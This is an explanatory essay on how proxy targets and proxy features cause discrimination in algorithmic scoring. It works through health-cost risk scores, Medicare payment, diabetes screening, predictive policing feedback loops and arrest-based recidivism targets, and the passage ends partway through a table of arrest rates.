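# Proxy variables and optimisation targets as sources of discrimination in algorithmic systems

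## Goals, measured targets and the two kinds of proxy

Hospitals, lenders, employers, tax authorities and social media companies use software to score people or content, and then act on the scores. The software uses recorded quantities, such as health spending, loan repayments, arrests or clicks, which often stand in for something harder to measure. When the stand-in fits one social group worse than another, a system can predict the stand-in accurately and still put that group at a disadvantage. The inputs can cause a separate problem. Discrimination law restricts decisions based on protected characteristics such as race, sex and age. A developer may delete these from the data but leave in a postcode or a first name that carries much of the same information. Writers use the word "proxy" for both the stand-in and this kind of input, so the two need to be distinguished.

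### From records to a decision

A hypothetical hospital runs a programme for patients who need extra care, with weekly phone calls from a nurse and help with medicines. It has places for only a fraction of its patients and wants to give them to the sickest. This is the system's goal, meaning what the people who run the system want from it.

The hospital's data scientists start with records of past patients, say everyone it treated two years ago. For each patient, they take facts known at the start of that year, such as age, diagnoses and prescriptions, as the input features. Then they choose a quantity recorded afterwards, perhaps the cost of the patient's care over the next twelve months, and train a model to predict it. This quantity is the target, or label. Training searches for the combination of features that comes closest to the target across all those past patients. For a current patient,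 the hospital knows the features but not next year's cost, so the model predicts it. That prediction is the patient's score. Somebody sets a cut-off, and the hospital offers a place to every patient who scores above it.

These records have no entry for "need". *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example. Healthcare need is a construct that nobody observes directly, so a data scientist might predict the cost of care instead. A target that stands in for a construct in this way is called a proxy target.

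### Someone has to choose the target

The idea that this choice can itself discriminate owes much to *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law review article on data mining and US employment law. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) counts five ways the article says discrimination can arise unintentionally. The first is through defining the target, and the others are through labelling examples, collecting data, selecting features and proxies. An employer who wants software to find "good" employees must decide what good means, and some definitions "may have a greater or lesser adverse impact on protected classes" (Barocas and Selbst, 2016).

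Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrates the point with punctuality. Suppose an employer defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people live further from the city centre and lose more time to traffic jams and late trains. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the definition puts them at a disadvantage, even where they outperform their colleagues at everything else. This happens even though the attendance records are accurate and complete.

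The hospital faces a similar choice. It could reasonably measure "needs extra care" by next year's cost, the number of emergency admissions or the number of poorly controlled chronic conditions, and each measure would rank the patients differently. People who go to the emergency department because they have no family doctor may well rank high on admissions and low on cost.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how such disparities can arise. The quality that the target captures, such as punctuality, may be more common in one group. An employer can sometimes defend using such a target, but less easily if another would serve the business as well and burden the disadvantaged group less. An employer could also choose a target because it tracks race. Under US law, disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact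 means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification.

Mismeasurement is another cause, and it is harder to detect. Police forces and courts use arrests as a stand-in for crime, but arrests give a racially skewed picture of who commits it. Error in the target that differs systematically between groups is called label bias. Developers normally check a model against records held back from training, but those records contain the same error, so a model that reproduces it passes the check. Lastly, the available features may predict the target better for one group than for another, in which case the model makes more mistakes about the less predictable group.

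In practice the data usually come before the definition, the reverse of the logical order that Barocas and Selbst describe. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen their targets. Most made do with the data they had. When a target proved hard to predict, they might swap it for another. They were flexible about validity, meaning whether the target measured what they had in mind, but several were strict about predictive performance. One decided whether a project went ahead using a fixed threshold of 0.7 on a standard measure of how well a score ranks cases, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Another, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so.

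A sample of fifteen people recruited through the researchers' own professional networks cannot show how common these habits are, but Passi and Barocas saw something similar during six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. Team members negotiated how to define the problem as they worked and rarely considered ethics explicitly. If a team chooses the target that is easiest to predict, that target may not be the one closest to the goal. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call the gap between target and goal "target-construct mismatch" and list it among the recurring shortcomings of systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future.

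Some systems are objectionable even when there is no gap between the goal and the measured target. Passi and Barocas describe US colleges that predict how much of a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol. A college can split a $20,000 scholarship, enough for one poor student's full tuition at some schools, into four discounts for wealthier applicants and take in an extra $240,000 over four years. The target may match the college's goal very well, but critics object to the goal itself.

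### What the word "proxy" refers to

A proxy feature is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic. If the hospital's model uses postcodes and the city is racially segregated, the postcode is a proxy feature for race. Two papers from 2025 use the word "proxy" differently. Guerdan and colleagues use "proxy variable" to mean the target, while *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* defines proxies as "features that correlate with protected attributes".

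The two problems can occur separately, and fixing one may not fix the other. Deleting the postcode does not correct a cost target that under-records illness in one group, and a perfect measure of illness would not stop the postcode from carrying information about race. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), a statement to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, puts proxy features among the problems of models that are "too good". Its example is Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but dropped it because residential segregation ties distance to race.

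Auditors use the word "proxy" in yet another way. To compare outcomes for Black and white customers, an auditor needs to know each customer's race, but US lenders are generally not allowed to collect that information outside mortgage lending. A common workaround is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts from the racial make-up of people with the customer's surname, weights each group's share by how likely its members are to live in the customer's area, and rescales the results to add up to one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) uses the term "proxy model" for any model that fills in a missing protected characteristic like this. The auditor wants this kind of proxy to correlate with race, and worries that the correlation is too weak.

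If a fifth of the people whom the method labels Black are in fact white, the average outcome for that group is four-fifths the Black average plus one-fifth the white average, so the measured gap shrinks. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derive this mixing effect for the regressions that auditors commonly run. With real data from North Carolina, they found that the distortion could shrink or widen the gap, because the labelling errors also varied with the racial composition and economic conditions of the neighbourhood.

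Even writers who have only proxy features in mind disagree about what makes something one. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares two sentences: "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first describes a correlation in the world, while the second describes what a particular model does. Tschantz breaks the definitions he found into seven elements. (He calls the protected characteristic the "target", which invites confusion with the quantity a model predicts.) Applied to the hospital's postcodes, they are:

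- Capacity: how accurately the postcode recovers a patient's race.
- Use: whether the postcode affects the score.
- Target unused: whether the model leaves out race itself.
- Bottom-line impact: whether scores end up differing by race.
- Consequential use: whether using the postcode produces that difference, which might have come from some other input.
- Capacity-induced use: whether the model relies on the postcode because it carries information about race.
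- Substitution: whether leaving out race is what makes the model turn to the postcode.

Some authors require only capacity, so they count any input correlated with race as a proxy for it. Others require both capacity and use. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz also require that the input be used because of its capacity. An example with all seven elements is a textbook case, but Tschantz finds no smaller set of elements that is clearly both necessary and sufficient.

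Tschantz's examples suggest that capacity alone is a poor criterion. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, yet it seems odd to accuse a model of proxy discrimination for using the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia. The correlation also depends on the population, since an input might have no connection with race across the state of Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. Almost any interesting variable has some correlation with race, so banning every input with capacity would rule out nearly all classification. He concludes that the term names a cluster of related concerns and works badly as a category of forbidden inputs.

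Proxy targets fall outside his analysis. He imagines a parole board that wants to know who will reoffend but has records only of reconvictions. He grants that predicting reconviction instead could be called "proxying", but sets the issue aside by assuming that everyone accepts reconviction as the thing to predict. Barocas has used the word "proxy" in several senses. In the testimony with Selbst, proxies are features correlated with a protected class. In their article, features also serve as "potential proxies" for the outcome that a model predicts. In the paper with Passi, proxies are stand-in targets. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), a study of practitioners who work with demographic data, mentions the dangers of "proxies for salient attributes or target variables" in a single phrase. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*,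 complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" across the field. It therefore helps to check what a proxy stands for each time the word appears.

### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

Whichever problem they suspect, researchers need ways to compare how a system treats two groups. Suppose the hospital's model scores each patient as high or low, and every patient with a high score gets a place on the programme. A year later, the hospital checks which patients turned out to be high-cost. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern of an example in course notes from the University of Toronto.

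| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High score (gets a place) | 200 | 100 |
| High score, high-cost | 120 | 60 |
| Low score, high-cost | 40 | 45 |
| **Selection rate** | 20% | 10% |
| **Overall error rate** | 12% | 8.5% |
| **False-positive rate** | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| **False-negative rate** | 25% | 43% |
| **High-cost share among high scores** | 60% | 60% |
| **High-cost share among low scores** | 5% | 5% |

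Group B's selection rate, the share of the group that the system picks, is half of group A's. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. Machine-learning researchers have turned that rule into a metric called "disparate impact", but Watkins and Chen (2024) point out that this use of the term conflicts with its legal meaning.

The overall error rate is the share of patients for whom the score was wrong, and it is lower for group B. It combines two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of patients who were not high-cost but got a high score (80 of 840 in group A). The false-negative rate is the share of high-cost patients whom the model missed, and it is much higher for group B (45 of 105) than for group A (40 of 160). Missed patients matter most in a programme that offers help, whereas false positives would be the greater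 worry for a parole board that detains people based on a score. A lecturer at Carnegie Mellon University rightly asked exactly which error measures the idea of equal error rates refers to.

Calibration means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. The model in the table is calibrated because, in both groups, a high score means a 60% chance of high costs and a low score means a 5% chance.

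So the same model is fair by one measure and unequal by the others, and better calculation would not remove the conflict. High costs are more common in group A (16% of patients) than in group B (10.5%). *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that when base rates differ, a calibrated tool will in general have unequal false-positive and false-negative rates. It also argues that equal false-positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. Others want both calibration and equal error rates, and look for ways to trade one off against the other.

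Every percentage in the table's last five rows depends on counting high-cost patients, because cost is what the hospital has on record. If people in group B receive less treatment for the same illness, some of the 895 recorded as low-cost are very sick. The model would still be calibrated for cost, but the hospital would have to measure patients' health in some other way to find out whether it was calibrated for need.

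## How a mismeasured target disadvantages a group: health costs and health needs

The hypothetical hospital in the previous section had a model calibrated for cost but could not tell whether it was also calibrated for need. A model calibrated for cost can be far from calibrated for need, and simple algebra shows how far.

### When the error depends on the group

Write N for a patient's true need and T for the recorded target, both in dollars. Then

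T = N + e

where e is the error in the record. Much error is harmless. If e is pure noise, unrelated to any of the model's inputs, it averages out over thousands of patients. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that in this case more information still improves predictions of the true quantity, even though the model learns from the noisy one. A constant error does no harm to a ranking either. If the records understate everyone's need by $1,000, the patients stay in the same order and the hospital can lower its cut-off.

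The error e is label bias when its average differs between groups. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which classifies the kinds of error that targets can contain, calls this "group-dependent error" when the groups differ by race or gender.

Now suppose the model is calibrated for the target. Among patients with score s, the average of T is s in both groups. Since N equals T minus e, it follows that

average need at score s = s − average error at score s

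Among patients with the same score, any difference between the groups in average error produces an equal and opposite difference in average need. If the records understate need by $2,000 more in group B than in group A, then B patients need $2,000 more care on average than A patients with the same score. Improving the model with more data or a better algorithm would bring the scores closer to T but would not change the gap in N.

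*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines a target as biased if people with the same score have different average true outcomes depending on their group, even when the model predicts the target as well as the inputs allow for each group.

In a linear regression, the weight on each input is the sum of the weights it would get for predicting need and for predicting the measurement error. An input can therefore receive weight only because it tracks the measurement error. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) gives a formula for the resulting distortion and a lower bound on the error in predicting the true outcome.

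### Two groups, one cut-off

Suppose, using invented figures, that a patient's need is the number of chronic conditions they have. Each condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year in group A but only $1,500 in group B, because B patients get less treatment for the same illness. Spending stays the same from year to year. If need is valued at group A's rate, spending measures it correctly in group A but understates it by $500 per condition in group B, so the error grows as B patients get sicker.

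A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score, $6,000, to a group A patient with three conditions and a group B patient with four, because each goes on to cost $6,000. But at group A's rate of $2,000 per condition, the group B patient's need is $8,000.

The hospital sets the programme's cut-off at $8,000. Patients in group A reach it with four conditions, but patients in group B need six, because five bring them only to $7,500. The programme therefore excludes all group B patients with four or five conditions, while admitting all group A patients who are equally ill.

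The 25% difference in spending can produce a much larger difference in places. Suppose each group has 60 patients with four conditions, 30 with five and 10 with six. Group A then gets 100 places and group B gets 10. The gap is this large because few patients in either group are very sick, and most are close to the cut-off, where a moderate error is enough to keep them out.

Deleting group membership from the data changes nothing if the model has last year's spending as an input. Last year's spending predicts next year's perfectly in both groups, and it already reflects the lower spending on group B. The table compares three sets of inputs, assuming that as many A patients as B patients have any given number of conditions.

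| Inputs | Score of an A patient with five conditions | Score of a B patient with five conditions | Conditions needed to enter: A | Conditions needed to enter: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's spending | $10,000 | $7,500 | 4 | 6 |
| Number of conditions and group | $10,000 | $7,500 | 4 | 6 |
| Number of conditions only | $8,750 | $8,750 | 5 | 5 |

A model given only the number of conditions must apply one rate to everybody, and the best-fitting rate is $1,750 per condition. Its cost predictions are the worst in the table, too low for group A and too high for group B, but it is the only version that ranks patients correctly by need. Adding group membership corrects the cost predictions but puts group B at a disadvantage again. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that fitting separate models for each group to a biased target can itself introduce unfairness in the true outcome.

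Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar effect in more realistic data, using synthetic patient records that imitate those of a real hospital. They trained two models to predict next year's medical costs. One used all 150 available predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the other used only the 128 that describe current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

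Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' general rule is that developers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike in every other input, the target tends to rise with it while the true quantity falls, or the reverse. Applying the rule takes some knowledge of the true quantity, which developers usually lack. The researchers therefore say that developers need a theory of how their data came about, and cannot simply give the algorithm every available input.

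Collecting more records on the disadvantaged group may not help either. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that even under fairly weak label bias, adding such records to the training data can make the outcome less fair, and that leaving the group out altogether may be preferable. In the example, a model trained only on A patients' conditions would apply $2,000 per condition to everyone and admit B patients at four conditions. The paper also reports that label bias did the most damage in data sets whose other inputs made group membership easy to recover.

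### A risk score in use across the United States

The best-known evidence of label bias in a working system concerns this target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial risk score that US health systems and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

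The paper does not name the product. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro. The AI Incident Database, which includes Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), lists the scores under the company Optum.

Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, so they usually have to guess why its results differ between groups. This team had the inputs, the target, the scores and the patients' later health records. The data, from 2013–2015, covered a large academic hospital's primary care patients whose insurance contracts made the hospital bear some of the financial risk. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white and no other race. All were insured, 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly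 covers people over 65.

The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, and predicts the patient's total medical spending the following year. Its developer deliberately left race out. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. It asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

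| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of the score | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Actual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Average active chronic conditions, all patients | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Average annual cost, all patients | $8,442 | $7,540 |

At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. The two groups' costs were within 5% of each other at both the median score and the top of the score range. The score was therefore roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness, as in the two-group example.

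Obermeyer and colleagues compared test results as well as counts of conditions, which are a crude measure of health. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, poorer kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. The difference was 5.7 mmHg in systolic blood pressure and 0.6 percentage points in HbA1c, a measure of long-run blood sugar. From earlier clinical research, the team calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

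An auditor could easily have missed the underspending on Black patients, because the last row of the table shows that they cost more than white patients on average. An earlier abstract of the same research, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), separates two opposing effects. Black patients were sicker, which raised their costs, but hospitals and clinics spent less on them for the same illnesses. Spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 lower than on white patients with the same specific conditions.

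Black patients also had a different mix of spending, with lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers poor patients face, such as transport, childcare and time off work, and to relations between patients and doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, in which those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital data cannot show how much each cause contributed.

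### From 17.7% to 46.5%

The researchers ran a simulation to measure how the gap affected places on the programme. They repeatedly compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

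These percentages are shares of the patients whom the score flags automatically, though the abstract somewhat loosely describes them as percentages of patients "receiving additional help". The simulation also uses how ill patients turned out to be, which nobody knows when the scores are produced. It measures how far the original ranking departed from equal treatment of equal illness, not what a hospital should expect from a better model. The models the team later trained produced a smaller change.

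Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, so they had the chance to correct the score, but they corrected little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the score, at the hospital's actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

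### Training on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. None used race as an input, and they differed only in the target, which was total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

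| Target | Share of all total costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, but none is far behind on the others. The share of Black patients in the top group varies much more than accuracy does, nearly doubling from the total-cost model to the chronic-conditions model. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily treat the three targets as nearly interchangeable.

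After finishing the analysis, the team contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, with which they had no previous connection. The company repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process the same but changed the target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

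This result is strong evidence that the choice of target caused the disadvantage. The inputs still included past costs and excluded race, so the change in target must account for the improvement. The result is weaker evidence about patient care, because the company was testing scores on existing records. The paper describes a plan to build a better predictor and include it in a future version, but reports no results from one in use.

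This analysis uses chronic illness as the measure of need and assumes that the sickest patients gain most from extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues say health systems make this assumption because it is hard to estimate how much each patient would benefit. A target meant to measure benefit directly could also have label bias. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a lung cancer model that predicts the years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, which researchers attribute partly to income and geography. Critics worry that the model may therefore count social disadvantage as a smaller benefit from screening.

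### The case for cost

Developers have reasonable grounds for using cost to measure health needs. Every set of insurance claims includes it, and it combines all kinds of illness in one number. Obermeyer himself, in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, called it "a very efficient way to summarize" a person's health care needs and pointed out that the data need no cleaning. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

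Insurers also pay the bills, and one purpose of care management is to reduce them. If a company wants to predict what its members will cost next year, its target matches its goal and there is no label bias. According to the earlier abstract, the algorithm optimises the right variable from the private perspective, and the harm comes from the difference between what the companies want and what society wants from health care.

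I think the defence of predicting total costs works for budgeting, where a forecast is wrong only if the claims come out differently, but fails for choosing patients. Care management programmes generally raise spending on primary care and home help, and work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, so the costs worth predicting are the avoidable ones. The model trained on total costs captured 18.7% of these, barely more than the chronic-conditions model's 18.2%. The model trained on avoidable costs captured 21.5%, and the Black share of the patients it selected was 1.5 times the share under the total-cost model. On these figures, even a hospital that cared only about money would have reason to drop total cost as its target. The figures come from one hospital, though, and they show who ran up avoidable costs, which is not quite the same as whose costs a nurse could have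 prevented.

Medicare offers a harder test because the payer does want to predict spending. More than half of Medicare's members belong to Medicare Advantage, which pays private plans a fixed amount for each member. The government sets that amount with a regression that predicts a person's spending from their demographics and diagnoses. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, approximated that regression with records of 4.3 million people in traditional Medicare, whose spending data the government uses to fit it.

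The formula predicted higher spending than actually occurred for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander members. Reitsma and colleagues think actual spending was low because these patients had trouble getting care, so lower payments that matched it would perpetuate the shortfall. To estimate what adequate spending might be, they fitted a regression to non-Hispanic white members only and applied it to everyone else. Payments based on this estimate would be $300 to $518 higher per member in the minority groups.

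The plans might not spend the extra money on those members, and Reitsma and colleagues say that policymakers would need further measures to stop insurers from gaming the change. But their argument shows that the aim of only predicting spending does little to justify the choice of target when the prediction also determines how much money is available for care.

### What has changed since 2019

Researchers and developers now know about the problem, but there is little evidence that they have stopped using cost as a target. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) wrote *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, after working with dozens of them. It tells organisations to write down an algorithm's "ideal target" and its "actual target" and compare the two. They report that they had repeated the 2019 finding in other settings, and that choosing the wrong target was far more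 common than choosing the right one but predicting it poorly for some groups. These claims are based on their experience with the organisations they worked with, not on a survey.

The *Playbook* also gives a plausible account of how a cost target can go unnoticed. In its worked example, the head of a population health team describes a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention. When asked which variable it predicts, they say "risk". Only the developer's promotional material identifies the variable as total medical spending over the next year.

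Some developers of other medical tools have changed their targets. Coots and colleagues describe an example from heart disease. The early Framingham Risk Score predicted only coronary heart disease, leaving out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure.

For care management, the same review still describes predicting future medical expenses as "a common strategy", although the source it cites is the 2019 study. More recently, Bacaj (2026) writes in *Finding the Right Five Percent* that many approaches to sorting patients by risk still emphasise their past use of health care. Bacaj is an executive at Conifer Health Solutions, which works in this business, and so has a commercial interest in calling the existing tools blunt. Past use may also be an input to those tools rather than their target. In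 the two-group example, however, past spending was the input that carried group B's disadvantage into the score.

Medicare's payment formula still predicted spending when Reitsma and colleagues wrote in September 2025. Cost is probably also still widely used to choose patients, but none of these sources gives the number of tools that have switched to a measure of health.

### When the target is a doctor's diagnosis

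Replacing cost with chronic conditions brings the target closer to need, but a condition enters a patient's record only after someone diagnoses it. If doctors miss more illness in one group, a count of diagnoses has label bias too. The hospital's accounts record cost accurately, and the mistake is using it to stand for need. A diagnosis is meant to record what the developer cares about, but does so less completely for some groups. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) calls this label measurement bias. It can affect any target that records an expert's judgement, including the supervisors' ratings that employers use to train hiring software.

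Measuring the error requires a second record of the same illness that does not depend on seeing a doctor. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a large US government survey, provides one for diabetes. It asks participants whether a doctor has ever told them they have the disease, and also gives them a blood test. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used the survey's data from 2011 to 2018 on about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70 to train a model that predicts a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They then compared the model's scores with a fuller measure, which counted people as diabetic if they had either a diagnosis or a positive blood test.

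The model underestimated the risk for every group, but most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. A likely reason is unequal access to care. Black patients, for example, visit primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health, so doctors have fewer chances to find the disease.

Including race as an input did not prevent the model's error. Race did help when the target was the fuller measure. A model without race gave some white and Asian people the same estimated risk of 1%, although about 0.5% of those white people and 1.6% of those Asian people had diabetes. Adding race corrected this. When the target is diagnosis, however, including race also helps the model reproduce differences in how often doctors find the disease.

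Suppose doctors find 80% of diabetes cases in group A and 60% in group B, and a model perfectly predicts each patient's chance of being diagnosed. Its score is then 80% of the true risk for a patient in group A and 60% for a patient in group B. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use a threshold of 1.5%, above which screening is likely to do a patient more good than harm. A patient in group A reaches that score at a true risk of about 1.9%, but a patient in group B reaches it only at 2.5%. Both groups miss some useful screening, but group B misses more.

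The error is a particular problem here because screening is meant to find people with undiagnosed diabetes, and the training data label those people as healthy. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not report how many patients would go unscreened as a result, which depends on how many people have a true risk close to the threshold. Coots and colleagues used the same survey to compare models with and without race, both predicting the fuller measure. The two models gave 94% of people the same screening recommendation, even though the one without race was clearly miscalibrated.

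## Official records as targets: arrests, tax audits, child welfare and benefit fraud

Police forces, tax authorities and welfare offices mostly record what they find when they investigate someone, and they choose whom to investigate. A tax authority knows what it found on the returns it audited but very little about the errors on the rest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

If inspectors check twice as many residents in one of two similar neighbourhoods, they will record about twice as many offenders there. This creates a feedback loop if the agency then uses a model trained on those records to decide where to send inspectors, because those decisions shape the data on which the model is next trained.

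### Predicting where police will record crime

Police forces buy predictive software to send patrols where crime is about to happen, but the software's target is recorded crime. Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined this difference in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest US vendors. The algorithm uses the type, place and time of past crimes to forecast the next day's crime rate for every square on a map, and flags the squares with the highest rates for extra patrols. It uses no information about individuals, including their race.

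To see what police records leave out, Lum and Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not rely on police data. They chose drug offences because a national health survey asks people about drug use. They applied the survey's figures to a simulated population with the same make-up as Oakland's, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

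The researchers then ran the algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents with extra patrols at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The researchers described the software as "predicting future policing, not future crime".

The first run assumed that extra patrols would not change what the police recorded. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm had sent a patrol, and fed the new total into the next day's forecast. The gap between the forecasts for the flagged squares and those for the rest of the city grew steadily.

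In an invented example, two districts each have 500 drug offences a week. Police have long patrolled district A more heavily, so they record 60 of these offences there and 50 in district B. Each district's forecast is its average number of recorded offences over the last four weeks. The district with the higher forecast gets an extra patrol, which raises the number of offences recorded there by 20%.

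| Week | Forecast for A | Recorded in A | Forecast for B | Recorded in B | Forecast for A ÷ forecast for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 72 | 50 | 50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 63 | 72 | 50 | 50 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 66 | 72 | 50 | 50 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 69 | 72 | 50 | 50 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 72 | 72 | 50 | 50 | 1.44 |

In week 1 the patrol goes to A and finds 12 extra offences. Those 12 raise the average for week 2, so the patrol goes back to A, and the cycle repeats. The gap more than doubles, from 10 recorded crimes to 22, while actual offending stays equal. The gap stops growing in week 5 only because the patrol always adds the same 20%. If the police sent more officers as the forecast rose, the gap would keep widening.

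The loop can start from unbiased records. Suppose police record 50 crimes a week in both districts until, by chance, they record 54 in A. The forecast for A rises to 51, the patrol goes there, and from then on police record 60 crimes a week in A and 50 in B. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's reply to critics, *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum likewise argued that even representative data would become unrepresentative once the algorithm began directing patrols.

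The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not use actual PredPol predictions. PredPol told Mic (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*) that it does not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Others objected that people do not always use drugs at home, so where users live is a poor guide to where drug crime occurs. HRDAG answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors.

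The objection about drug crime is the most serious. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts, so extra patrols should add fewer of these crimes to the records than drug offences. Lum and Isaac reply that willingness to call the police also varies between neighbourhoods. Such differences would bias the starting data but would not by themselves produce a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac also assumed the 20% increase, so their simulation cannot show how many extra crimes real patrols record.

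Field experiments in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols directed by predictive software and control patrols. This suggests that the software did not make arrests more skewed than they already were, but it does not show that the existing pattern of arrests matched the pattern of crime.

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica before closing at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, took over parts of the business.

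### Arrest as a stand-in for violent offending

Courts and parole boards use risk assessment instruments to score how likely a person is to offend again, but the target these instruments predict is usually a new arrest. There is ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop. Researchers who test these instruments have therefore turned to arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion.

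Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested whether arrests for violent offences can be trusted in this way. They used about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

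| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

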